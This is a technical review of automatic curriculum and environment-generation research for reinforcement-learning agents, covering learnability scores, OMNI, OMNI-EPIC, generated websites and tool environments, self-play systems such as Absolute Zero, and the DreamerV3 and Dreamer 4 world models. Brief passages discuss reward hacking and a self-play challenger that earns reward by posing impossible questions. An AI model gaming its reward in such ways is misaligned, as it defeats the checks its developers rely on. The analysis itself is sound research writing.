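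SFL's agents did better on their worst levels than the other methods' agents did on theirs, in every setting where the researchers ran this test. The gap in average performance was much smaller. With one robot, all the methods solved about the same share of levels, and most methods performed similarly on Minigrid's hand-made levels. With four robots, the older methods did not beat domain randomisation.

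The experiments support the theory behind regret fairly well. The researchers built an idealised version of SFL that scored levels by 1 − p and drew only levels known to be solvable, which comes close to true regret. This version matched SFL on JaxNav, but without the solvability check it did poorly because the score gave impossible levels high scores. Replacing MaxMC with learnability in PLR and ACCEL also improved them, which is good evidence that the scores were limiting those algorithms.

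The exact shape of p(1 − p) seems to matter less than excluding levels that the agent always fails or always solves. A cruder version of SFL treated all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good. It still beat the older methods on JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by less than the standard version did. On JaxNav, a score that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 did slightly better than one that peaked at 0.5.

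SFL needs extra attempts to make its estimates. Fast simulators that run thousands of levels in parallel get through these attempts quickly. Training on JaxNav with one robot took about 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with PLR. With four robots, SFL took about 25 hours and ACCEL about 18. Both methods made the same number of learning updates in the four-robot runs, so SFL had more computing time. The extra attempts would take much longer on a slow simulator.

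The researchers also limited their claims to environments where an attempt either succeeds or fails and chance plays no part, which rules out the coin toss. For tasks with graded rewards, they suggested using the variance of the rewards over repeated attempts, but a task decided by chance would score highly on that measure too.

Other researchers have since adopted the score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses p(1 − p) to choose its levels and cites these findings as the reason.

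### A second attempt at estimating regret

Mead and colleagues revisited regret using a harder version of Minigrid, in which levels contain a key and a locked door. In most random levels, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. Only a few have a door that blocks the only route to the goal, and these require a new skill.

The Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA) score identifies attempts that went well and then went wrong. Suppose an agent's predicted return is 0.3 at the start of a maze and rises to 0.7 when it picks up the key, but it then fails to reach the goal and earns nothing. If the prediction of 0.7 was accurate, a better policy could have earned at least that much, so the agent fell short by at least 0.7.

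Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the underlying inequality is:

Regret ≥ maxₖ [r₀ + … + rₖ₋₁ + V(sₖ)] − V(s₀)

The bracket contains the rewards collected before step k plus the value of the position reached at that step. The inequality holds if the environment is deterministic and V is the policy's true value, but in practice V is a network's estimate. Mead and colleagues therefore compare the best point with what followed over stretches of different lengths, and average the results over the whole attempt.

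An overconfident value function could still give an impossible level a high score. To prevent this, MNA sets the score to 0 for any level that the agent has never solved. Solvable levels that the agent hasn't solved yet therefore also score 0, as they do under learnability.

The researchers also trained a new kind of teacher, called DEGen, which builds each part of the maze just before the agent sees it, rather than laying out the whole maze in advance. The teacher therefore receives rewards throughout the episode and can more easily connect them with its decisions. It also avoids making decisions about parts of the maze that the agent never visits.

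On ordinary Minigrid, MNA improved both PLR and ACCEL, and DEGen eventually matched or beat them after a slower start. When levels included keys and doors, PLR did extremely poorly with MaxMC or PVL, but with MNA it did better than every other method except DEGen. SFL also did poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability may discard too much information, because it considers only whether an attempt succeeded, not what happened along the way. The rarity of levels with keys can't fully explain SFL's poor performance, since PLR with MNA also relied on randomly generated levels.

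DEGen's lead grew when the training mazes expanded from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. But its training took about four times as long as PLR's or ACCEL's, and the researchers compared the methods after equal numbers of learning updates. It is unclear how much of the lead would remain if the other methods had the same computing time. DEGen also requires information about which part of the level the agent is looking at, which is easy to get in a grid and much harder in a three-dimensional game.

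SFL's success in four settings therefore didn't show that learnability is the best score in general. SFL did poorly with keys and doors, which were a small change to one of the environments where it had previously done well.

### Adding a judgment of interest

A task can have the right difficulty and still not be worth training on. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is learnable, so a system that selects tasks by difficulty would keep choosing them indefinitely.

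OMNI calls a task interesting if it is, roughly, worth learning and sufficiently different from what the agent can already do. It relies on a language model to judge this, because the model has learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting or boring. It offers no formula because of Goodhart's law: tasks chosen to maximize a formula's score may no longer be interesting.

For a fixed list of tasks, Zhang and colleagues sort the list as follows:

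1. OMNI takes the unsorted task with the highest success rate and labels it interesting.
2. The language model receives the interesting tasks so far and identifies which of the remaining tasks are boring by comparison.
3. OMNI repeats both steps until every task has a label.

If the agent is best at "collect wood", that task becomes interesting first. The model then labels "collect 2 wood" and similar tasks boring, and the next interesting task might be "place table".

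OMNI then divides the learning-progress weight of the boring tasks by 1,000. Suppose one interesting task and nine boring variations all have the same learning progress. The interesting task would get 10% of the training attempts if tasks were weighted by learning progress alone, but it gets about 99% with OMNI.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 tasks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, and labelled them interesting. They added 90 boring tasks that required doing the same things more times, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The figures are medians.

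| Method | Tasks learned, out of 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Uniform sampling is a weak baseline here, since about 91% of its attempts went to tasks that the agent could not do. Comparing OMNI with learning progress is more informative. OMNI's agent learned more of the interesting tasks. It also learned more of the boring ones, even though it rarely practised them, presumably because learning to collect wood, for example, helps an agent collect two pieces of it.

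The second test used BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions such as "go to a red ball". Zhang and colleagues chained up to five instructions to make 1,364 tasks. The agent learned one task with uniform sampling, four with learning progress and eight with OMNI. Even with OMNI, its average success rate across the tasks was only 0.75%.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the language model with an oracle, a hand-written list of which tasks were interesting. OMNI did almost as well as the oracle in both environments, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the language model was highly effective at identifying interesting tasks.

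### Who decided what was boring

The same researchers wrote the list of boring tasks, the oracle and the instructions to the language model. The Crafter instructions included three worked examples, one of which classed "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as boring for an agent that can collect wood. The BabyAI instructions described recombinations of familiar actions as uninteresting. The near-tie with the oracle therefore shows that the model could apply the researchers' rule to new cases, but it is much weaker evidence that the model's judgments of what is interesting match people's.

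Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tried other kinds of boring task. In one experiment they added 105 compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". These are a better test because none of the examples in the Crafter instructions involves a compound. After a shorter training run, OMNI's agent had learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress and 101 for the oracle. Counting only the interesting tasks, OMNI and the oracle each learned 11 and learning progress learned 9. The researchers still decided for themselves that compounds were boring, but the model needed less help to classify them in much the same way.

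The other experiment used synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The language model labelled these boring, as most people probably would. But the agent had no knowledge of English and had to learn each wording separately, so the oracle counted synonyms of the 15 original tasks as interesting. The agent learned 307 tasks with OMNI, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone, and 389 with the oracle.

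The researchers then added a sentence to the instructions explaining that the agent didn't understand synonyms. The model changed its verdicts, and the total rose to 393. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that OMNI adapts well when it has enough information. But they traced the mistake by comparing OMNI with the oracle, after finding that OMNI didn't consistently beat learning progress. The cause would have been harder to find in an environment too large to write an oracle for.

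They also tested a simpler judge, which converted each task description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar descriptions, and treated tasks in the same group as repeats. It performed as well as OMNI when the boring tasks were numerical repeats, but significantly worse when they were compounds, apparently because it treated a longer description as new even when the agent already had both skills. The main Crafter result therefore didn't require a language model's judgment, but the compound result is better evidence that such judgment helps.

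A final experiment removed the fixed list of tasks. In a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, GPT-4 was given the tasks the agent could and couldn't do, proposed three more, and wrote code to check for success. The agent learned 13 tasks to a success rate of at least 60%, compared with two when randomly generated tasks were selected by learning progress and none with uniform sampling. The experiment was a step towards *OMNI-EPIC*, in which a language model also writes the environment.

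Most of the random tasks were too hard, and some required meeting as many as ten conditions in sequence. GPT-4 may have helped mainly by proposing easier tasks, whether or not they were more interesting. Zhang and colleagues also counted only tasks that had already come up during sampling, so the experiment didn't measure how well the agent did on held-out tasks.

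## Environments written as code by language models

In OMNI's kitchen experiment, GPT-4 invented tasks for a ready-made kitchen and wrote the checks for them. *OMNI-EPIC*, which Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, describes a system in which language models also write the environment. The system starts from a task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and produces a program that simulates the bridge, rewards a robot for making progress and checks whether the robot reaches the other side.

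OMNI-EPIC presents writing environments as code as a possible route to Darwin Completeness, Clune's term for the ability to generate any possible learning environment. Python can in principle express any environment that a computer can simulate. In the experiments, though, the models wrote code only for the PyBullet physics simulator, so OMNI-EPIC could create only environments that PyBullet can simulate.

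### How a description becomes a task

The archive starts with three descriptions: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal. OMNI-EPIC then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a task at random from the archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, up to five that agents learned and five that they failed to learn. To measure similarity, it converts each task's description and code into a list of numbers and compares the lists.
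2. Claude 3 Opus receives these examples and describes a new task in words. Its instructions ask for a task that the robot could learn with its current skills and that is new, useful or surprising.
3. In a separate step, Claude 3 Opus writes the Python code for the task.
4. If the code doesn't run, OMNI-EPIC sends the error message back to the model, which tries to repair it. After five attempts, OMNI-EPIC drops the task.
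5. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. OMNI-EPIC discards the task if GPT-4o judges it uninteresting.
6. DreamerV3 trains an agent on the task for 2 million steps, starting from a policy that already solved the most similar task in the archive.
7. A success function decides whether the agent completed the task. After a failure, a language model can revise the environment once, for example by simplifying the world or changing the reward. The task then enters the archive as learned or failed.

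In most of the experiments, the agent controls a simulated R2D2 robot. The robot can move forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing. The agent receives 64-by-64-pixel images and the positions and speeds of the robot's joints. Training on one task takes about an hour on two GPUs.

For a task such as running forward, the reward function might depend on the robot's speed at every step, to give the agent feedback to learn from. The success function only has to check whether the robot passed a certain point. *OMNI-EPIC* argues that the success function is less open to reward hacking because it doesn't affect how the agent learns. But the same model writes both functions from the same description, so a misinterpretation of the task may make both wrong.

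The researchers also tried giving pictures of the attempt to a model that handles images and text, but it wasn't accurate enough in early tests. A more accurate model would be useful because it's hard to write code that recognises whether some boxes resemble an elephant.

### From a bridge with gaps to a moving bridge

One series of tasks in OMNI-EPIC starts with a seed task, crossing a bridge with gaps. OMNI-EPIC also generated a bridge without gaps whose segments rise and fall. After agents had learned to cross both, it generated a third bridge with both gaps and segments that rise and fall.

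The code moves the segments in a wave. The height of segment i at time t is:

hᵢ(t) = A sin(2π(t + iφ)/T)

Here A is 1 metre, T is 2 seconds, and φ is the delay between neighbouring segments. The largest height difference between neighbours is therefore 2A sin(πφ/T).

| | Bridge with gaps | Bridge with moving segments | Combined bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between platforms | 50 m | 20 m | 25 m |
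| Width of gaps | 2 m | No gaps | 1 m |
| Moving segments | None | 5 | 6 |
| Delay between neighbours (φ) | – | 0.4 s | 0.33 s |
| Largest height difference (calculated) | – | 1.18 m | 1.00 m |

The agent for the combined bridge started with the policy from the moving bridge and learned to cross. The researchers describe the combined bridge as more challenging. The robot must handle gaps and movement together, but the gaps are half as wide as on the first bridge, and the height differences are slightly smaller than on the second.

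The code for the combined bridge also contains mistakes. The last segment overlaps the end platform by a metre. More importantly, the robot only has to reach the platform according to the description, but the success function requires it to come within 0.25 metres of the centre of the platform, which is 3 metres wide. The model seems to have used half the platform's thickness instead of half its width. In a later task with a similar end platform, it used half the width, 1.5 metres.

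The agent still succeeded, probably because the reward encouraged it to keep approaching the centre. But a robot that crossed the bridge and stopped near the edge of the platform would have counted as a failure.

### A run that assumed every task was solved

The researchers showed the variety of OMNI-EPIC's tasks with a run of 200 iterations, leaving out tasks whose code didn't execute. They trained no agents in this run and assumed that every task could be completed. At an hour per task, training would have taken more than eight days.

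The tasks went well beyond the three seeds. They included kicking a ball past moving obstacles, delivering objects, crossing moving platforms and clearing restaurant tables. The researchers note that the seeds contained no moving objects, whereas many of the new tasks had moving platforms, buttons and levers. But these features did not come entirely from the system, because the prompts also had space for example environments, and the published examples include a boat that starts when the robot presses a button and a door that opens with a lever.

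Some of the tasks also look impossible for the robot. Claude 3 Opus was instructed not to suggest tasks that require grabbing, lifting or carrying things, which the robot can't do. Yet in one task, the robot has to bring back a ball that is too heavy to push all the way and has to be lifted or carried. Because the run assumed success, tasks like this could serve as stepping stones for new ones.

In another task, the robot must clear a construction site by picking up 15 pieces of debris and placing each in the correct bin. This robot cannot do the task as described, but the success function counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it and as placed when the piece touches the right bin. The robot could therefore complete the task by pushing the debris.

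The 200-iteration run is good evidence that language models can keep proposing varied tasks for that long, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn them.

### What happened when agents trained

The researchers also carried out five shorter runs in which agents did train. In the run they illustrated in detail, agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected 1 as uninteresting.

Failed tasks influenced the tasks OMNI-EPIC generated next. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform-crossing tasks didn't involve pushing objects. After another agent failed to get through an obstacle course, OMNI-EPIC generated an easier version. The researchers describe the new course as having fewer obstacles. In the code, the number fell only from ten to nine, but the obstacles now stood in a regular grid, and under the new description, hitting one no longer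 ended the attempt.

To test whether earlier skills helped, the researchers compared, on 25 tasks, agents that started from an existing policy with agents that started from scratch, and repeated the comparison five times. The median success rate was 63.2% with an existing policy and 36.8% without one, though the confidence intervals overlapped (42.1–69.5% and 31.6–53.7%). Every agent trained for 2 million steps on the task itself, but the existing policies had also trained on earlier tasks. The comparison shows that reusing a policy helps, but it doesn't show that less training is needed overall.

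Agents learned a smaller share of the tasks as the runs went on, but their advantage over agents trained from scratch grew. The researchers see this as a sign that the tasks were getting harder. That is plausible, since prior skills should matter more on harder tasks, but the runs were too short to show whether agents would have kept learning.

Further experiments removed parts of the system:

| Version | Tasks learned in the run shown |
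|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Generator sees no failed tasks | 7 |
| Generator sees randomly chosen tasks instead of similar ones | 5 |
| Prompt no longer asks for learnable tasks | 0 |

These are single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. For the last result, the altered prompt no longer mentioned learnability, but it also added a request for rich environments with a large number of diverse objects. Both changes may have contributed to the harder tasks.

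OMNI-EPIC also did better than simpler versions on the researchers' measures of diversity and progress, which themselves rely on language models.

Each agent in these runs trains for only one task. *OMNI-EPIC* offers no evidence that the agents generalise to other tasks, and the researchers acknowledge this. They expect a single agent could learn from many generated tasks, but didn't have the computing resources to try it. They did show that the method can train a four-legged robot with a different set of actions.

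### How often people agreed with the success function

The count of solved tasks is accurate only if the success functions are correct. The researchers tested the functions with 50 people from an online research platform, who read task descriptions, watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had succeeded. Each judgment took less than a minute. People and the success functions agreed 72.7% of the time.

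If the same rate applied to the 22 tasks that agents attempted in the pictured run, people would dispute about six of the verdicts. (Coincidentally or not, 16 out of 22 is also 72.7%, but the paper doesn't connect the two figures.)

The paper doesn't report the number of videos or the direction of the errors. The direction matters because a false report of success misleads the generator and may give later agents a starting policy that doesn't work, while a false report of failure may lead the generator to avoid tasks that an agent could have learned.

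The overall agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people thought the robot had succeeded. If they thought so 70% of the time, a function that always reported success would agree with them on 70% of the videos. Some disagreements may be the viewers' mistakes, since exact distances are hard to judge from a video. Even so, 72.7% agreement is a weak basis for a system that uses the functions' results to decide what to teach next.

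### Worlds for agents that are language models

Since 2025, much of the work on generated environments has focused on agents that are language models. Their environments are often software, such as a website, a database or a folder of files, so a language model can write the whole environment without simulating physics. Most of these systems use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result of the agent's work to determine the reward.

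*AutoGym* (2026) argues that environments now limit progress more than learning algorithms do. Fixed tasks don't change as agents improve, environments are expensive to build, and their tasks may leak into new models' training data. AutoGym generates environments with adjustable difficulty and changes the settings according to how well a model performs. Its environments covered a wide range of difficulty and remained challenging for leading models, though difficulty alone doesn't show that an environment is useful for training.

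Any such system has to produce tasks that make sense, can be completed and can be checked reliably. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) describes a five-stage process for creating terminal tasks. The process turns a rough description into precise instructions, with exact file locations and output formats, and sets up the files. One agent then writes a complete solution, and another writes the tests. If the solution passes the tests, the task can be completed in at least one way. This is stronger evidence than OMNI-EPIC has before training begins, although the tests could still check the wrong thing.

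*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that use websites. A language model writes a task together with a program that inspects the website's stored data. The program first helps check whether the task can run, and later checks whether the agent completed it. It is reliable because it always gives the same result for the same final state, but that result is valid only if the model translated the task correctly into code. The construction-site task shows how this translation can go wrong.

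### Half the tasks in some generated websites don't work

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) measured how often generated websites were broken. In the unfiltered websites, a bounded search over action sequences could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. On the other tasks, even a very good agent would fail, and training would treat a fault in the website as the agent's mistake.

Simple rules caught structural errors but missed faults in the steps needed to complete a task. In some cases, applying the rules reduced people's success rate on the websites. Asking a language model to check each website once also left many faults that blocked tasks.

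The researchers then trained agents on unfiltered and verified websites and tested them on held-out generated websites. Agents trained on unfiltered websites did poorly. Verification helped even when the agent received a reward only at the end of each attempt. Agents did best when trained on verified websites with rewards for intermediate progress, based on the website's actual state. These extra rewards helped less on unfiltered websites because the measures of progress were unreliable too.

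This is direct evidence that removing broken tasks improves training, but the tests used synthetic websites, so they don't establish how much the agents would improve on real ones.

### The checker affects what the agent learns

*Agent World Model* (2026) generates environments in which agents use software tools, and compares three ways of checking the agents' work. In the simplest, a language model reads a record of what the agent did. In the second, code compares the database before and after the attempt and inspects the agent's final answer. In the third, a language model receives the code's findings and decides whether the agent succeeded.

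The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter model performed after training with each checker. The benchmarks test tool use outside the generated environments. BFCLv3 focuses on calling software functions, τ² on helping users in conversation, and the third on using tools connected through MCP, a common software standard.

| Checker during training | BFCLv3 | τ², one attempt | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
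| Language model alone | 51.92 | 15.65 | 6.70 |
| Code alone | 55.66 | 14.93 | 6.15 |
| Code and language model | 64.50 | 22.57 | 6.70 |

On BFCLv3, checking solutions with both code and a language model led to a score almost nine points higher than code alone and nearly 13 points higher than a language model alone. On MCP, the combined checker did no better than the language model alone. Code alone did worse than a language model alone on two of the three benchmarks. The researchers explain that code can reject a correct solution when the environment has a fault, whereas a language model can take the fault into account. These comparisons measure the effect of the checker, not the total benefit of training in generated environments.

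The researchers also had language models judge 100 attempts five times each. One openly available judge, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, reached 88.1% agreement. The researchers interpret the high agreement between different models as a sign that the successes are real. The agreement is evidence that the verdicts are consistent, but they could still be wrong, because all the judges received the same kind of information and instructions and could have made the same mistakes.

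Some tasks, such as building a web application, have many good answers and no simple test. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to build small web applications. People, with help from language models, wrote lists of requirements, such as a panel opening after a click. The researchers used these lists both to generate training tasks and to judge the results.

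An application with an invalid format or faulty source code scored 0, and one that failed when it ran scored 0.1. A working application scored between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many requirements it missed and how serious the problems were. The checker also identified the parts of the code that probably caused each problem, so training could focus on them.

The model passed 41.25% of the tests on the MiniAppBench benchmark, compared with 26.85% for the same model after ordinary training on examples. On the ArtifactsBench benchmark, its score rose from 71.71 to 76.19. These substantial gains over a relevant baseline support the use of generated training tasks with detailed feedback. They do not show that the process can keep inventing new kinds of task, because "open-ended" in the paper's title refers to tasks with many acceptable answers, and people still decided what counted as success.

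### Absolute Zero's self-posed problems

In self-play, a model generates the problems that it then learns to solve. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a system called the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), in which one language model both proposes and solves small programming problems. Each problem has three parts: a program, an input and an output. Suppose a program removes duplicates from a list and sorts what remains. The input [3, 1, 3] then gives the output [1, 3]. AZR trains on three kinds of question about such examples:

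- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find a possible input.
- Induction: given inputs and outputs, work out the program.

For a deduction problem, the model proposes only the program and input. Python runs the program and supplies the output, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. AZR discards programs that produce errors. To encourage variety, the prompt includes some of the model's earlier problems and an instruction to write something different.

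AZR then attempts each problem several times and calculates its average success rate, p. The reward for proposing the problem is 1 − p, or 0 if AZR never solves it. The table compares this reward with learnability, p(1 − p), for an example with eight attempts.

| Successful attempts out of 8 | AZR's reward for the problem | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
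| 7 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the highest reward to problems that the model almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring problems of moderate difficulty. The reward is also more sensitive to luck than learnability is, since a single success in eight attempts raises it from 0 to 0.875. Rutherford and colleagues tested a similar, idealised score on robot navigation, and it worked well when they excluded impossible levels.

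The researchers tested AZR on coding and mathematics benchmarks. Code-specialised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points higher after training. The larger models gained more, though three sizes are too few to establish a general trend.

AZR also scored 1.8 points higher on average than earlier models that had trained on human-selected problems, in some cases tens of thousands of them. The lead is small, but AZR used none of those problems. Its mathematics results are more surprising because it practised only on code. The two 7-billion-parameter versions improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, compared with an average of 0.65 for models that had trained on human-selected coding problems.

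"Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. The underlying models had already learned from large amounts of text and code, which probably helped them propose sensible problems. The scores before and after training don't show whether AZR would keep improving if it ran longer.

### Self-play without an outside checker

Python gives AZR an independent way to check its answers. R-Zero, another system from 2025, starts with two copies of the same model. One becomes a challenger that poses problems, and the other becomes a solver. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, the challenger learns to pose problems at the edge of the solver's ability, so that both improve together. *LongZero* (2026) contrasts AZR, which verifies answers by running code, with R-Zero, which relies on the challenger and solver themselves. R-Zero's approach allows problems that no program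 can check, but mistakes that both models share are harder to catch.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses a single model as both challenger and solver, and rewards the challenger when the solver scores badly. If this is the only reward, the challenger can succeed by posing impossible questions, just as a maze teacher that tries to make its student fail can succeed by building unsolvable mazes.

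*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to agents that use tools to search for information. It argues that earlier self-play systems often did poorly on broad factual questions because they lacked varied data and tools. It reports that its agents match or exceed strong baselines that learned from human-selected questions and answers.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a systematic study which found that stable self-play requires controlling which problems enter training and tying the reward to something outside the model. When either failed, training usually collapsed, meaning it stopped producing useful improvement. The survey also reports that long conversations between language models tend to drift towards the same few patterns, whatever the original topic. A self-play system could lose variety in a similar way, even if every problem it generates has a correct answer.

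## Learned world models in DreamerV3 and Genie

In OMNI-EPIC, language models wrote the environments and DreamerV3 learned to act in them. DreamerV3 trains inside its own world model, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds for other agents and for people. Neither system selects the tasks an agent should learn.

### How DreamerV3 practises on predictions

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe DreamerV3 as three neural networks that train at the same time. The world model predicts the results of actions, the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and the actor is the policy. Training repeats this cycle:

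1. The agent acts in its environment and stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
2. An encoder compresses each stored observation into a short code, z. A second network keeps a running summary, h, of everything before it: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where a is the action. Together, h and z form the model's state.
3. The world model predicts the next code from h alone, before it receives the new observation. From the full state, it also predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, and it reconstructs the original observation. Training reduces the errors in all of these predictions.
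4. Starting from a stored moment, the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and the actor chooses again. This continues for about 15 steps. Researchers call it imagination, although it involves only codes and no pictures.
5. The critic learns to predict the returns of these imagined sequences, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that did better than the critic expected.
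6. The improved actor goes back to the environment and collects new experience.

Reconstructing the observation forces the code to keep information about the scene, even when the agent hasn't yet earned any reward.

The imagined sequences are very short. In Minecraft, which runs at 20 steps a second, 15 steps cover less than a second, so the critic has to estimate the value of everything that comes later. DreamerV3 combines the imagined rewards with the critic's estimates:

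Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and c is 1 unless the episode has ended. λ is 0.95, which gives most of the weight to the imagined sequence. γ is 0.997, so a reward counts for slightly less with each step of delay. A reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds in Minecraft, counts for about 5% of its value.

### One configuration for many domains

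Reinforcement learning algorithms usually need retuning for each new kind of problem. One game may give a single point for winning and another may give thousands of points a minute, so settings that work in the first can fail in the second. DreamerV3 handles such differences with several devices:

- It compresses large numbers with the function symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1). This turns 10 into 2.4 and 10,000 into 9.2, and hardly changes values close to 0.
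- When it predicts rewards and returns, it assigns probabilities to a series of possible values instead of outputting one number. If a situation leads to either 0 or 100, the network can represent both outcomes. The size of the numbers doesn't affect how strongly the network's weights change.
- It divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, unless that range is below 1. Large returns therefore don't drown out a small bonus for trying varied actions. Very small returns stay small, so the agent keeps exploring instead of reacting to noise.
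- It limits how hard training pushes the encoder towards predictable codes. With too much pressure, the encoder might drop a detail that matters, such as a ball a few pixels wide. With too little, the codes would contain clutter that is hard to predict.

Hafner and colleagues removed these devices one at a time on 14 tasks. Each device helped on average but was critical on only some tasks. DreamerV3 also depended more on learning to reconstruct its observations than on learning to predict rewards and values.

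The main experiments covered more than 150 tasks in eight domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Training budget | Result against earlier algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 57 | 200 million frames | Beat MuZero, using a fraction of its computation |
| ProcGen, games with randomised levels | 16 | 50 million frames | Beat the specialised algorithm PPG |
| DMLab, three-dimensional worlds | 30 | 100 million frames | Beat two algorithms that had ten times the data |
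| Atari100k, Atari with little data | 26 | 400,000 frames | Beat most rivals, but EfficientZero kept the record |
| Simulated robots, from body readings | 20 | 1 million steps | Matched the best |
| Simulated robots, from images | 20 | 1 million steps | Beat the best |
| BSuite, tests of specific abilities | 23 | Varies | Beat the best |
| Minecraft | 1 | 100 million steps | First to collect diamonds from scratch |

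Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist at Harvard, called the results "fantastic" in Scientific American (2025). They are strong evidence that one set of settings can work across very different problems. However, the researchers did adjust how often DreamerV3 reused its stored experience to suit each benchmark's budget. This ratio ranges from 32 to 1,024 in the preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023).

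DreamerV3 uses the same configuration across domains but trains separate agents. Hafner and colleagues list a single world model that works across domains as a goal for future research.

Most of the comparisons give each algorithm the same amount of experience, which favours algorithms that compute more per step. PPO, the standard algorithm that DreamerV3 beat in every domain, ran about ten times faster when the simulator was fast enough. DreamerV3's advantage is therefore clearest where experience is slow or expensive to collect.

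### The Minecraft diamond

Minecraft players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and craft tools. To get a diamond, a player first needs wood, then a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

Hafner and colleagues put the agent in a new random world in each episode, for up to 36,000 steps (30 minutes). It received a small image, its health and a count of the items it was carrying. It earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. It also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each heart it recovered.

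Ten DreamerV3 agents trained in Minecraft for 100 million steps each, and all ten found at least one diamond. None of the three algorithms compared with DreamerV3 found any. In the preprint, DreamerV3's average return at the end of training was 9.1, against 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO.

Finding a diamond at some point during training is much easier than finding one reliably. By the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Each run took about nine days on one GPU, with 64 copies of the game running at once. At 20 steps a second, 100 million steps come to about 58 days of play, although the paper gives about 100 days.

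The researchers also simplified the game. They made blocks break faster, because an agent that acts partly at random would struggle to hold a button down for hundreds of steps. They also let the agent craft an item with a single action instead of arranging materials on a grid.

Hafner and colleagues say the result was achieved without human data or curricula. DreamerV3 did learn without recordings of people playing, and nobody changed the order of its tasks during training. But the 12 rewards guided it toward the diamond. With γ at 0.997, a single reward for a diamond 20 minutes away would have had almost no influence on the agent's first actions, whereas the point for the first log came soon enough to affect them.

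DreamerV3's Minecraft result shows that it can master a long chain of skills from occasional rewards, which would be useful in any system that generates tasks. It doesn't show that an algorithm could have come up with the chain, because people chose the diamond as the goal and the items to reward on the way. Minecraft's terrain generator produced endless new worlds, but it took no account of what the agent could already do, and the goal was the same in all of them.

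### Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

DreamerV3 has to act in its environment to learn, but a half-trained robot that did this could damage itself or injure someone. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore trained its successor, Dreamer 4, entirely on recordings. These were 2,541 hours of Minecraft that contractors had played for VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, and they include every key press and mouse movement.

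Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict the next frame of video from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The researchers extend the model so that it also imitates the players and predicts rewards for a given task. They chose 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. Events logged in the recordings show when a player completed one.
3. The policy practises inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings and using the predicted rewards. The world model no longer changes in this phase, and a penalty discourages the policy from straying too far from how people play.

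Dreamer 4's world model has 2 billion parameters, whereas DreamerV3 has 200 million in total. Dreamer 4 generates a frame by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. A basic version needed 64 steps per frame and produced less than one frame a second. The researchers made the network more efficient and trained it to take larger steps, so that four are enough. The final model generates 21 frames a second on one GPU, slightly faster than Minecraft.

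To test Dreamer 4's world model of Minecraft, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis and none in Lucid, two earlier Minecraft models. The researchers chose the tasks. The model still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds and sometimes changes the items in the player's inventory.

They then tested the agent in 1,000 60-minute episodes of the real game. It worked through a fixed list of 25 instructions, beginning with ten logs and ending with diamonds. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained a given item.

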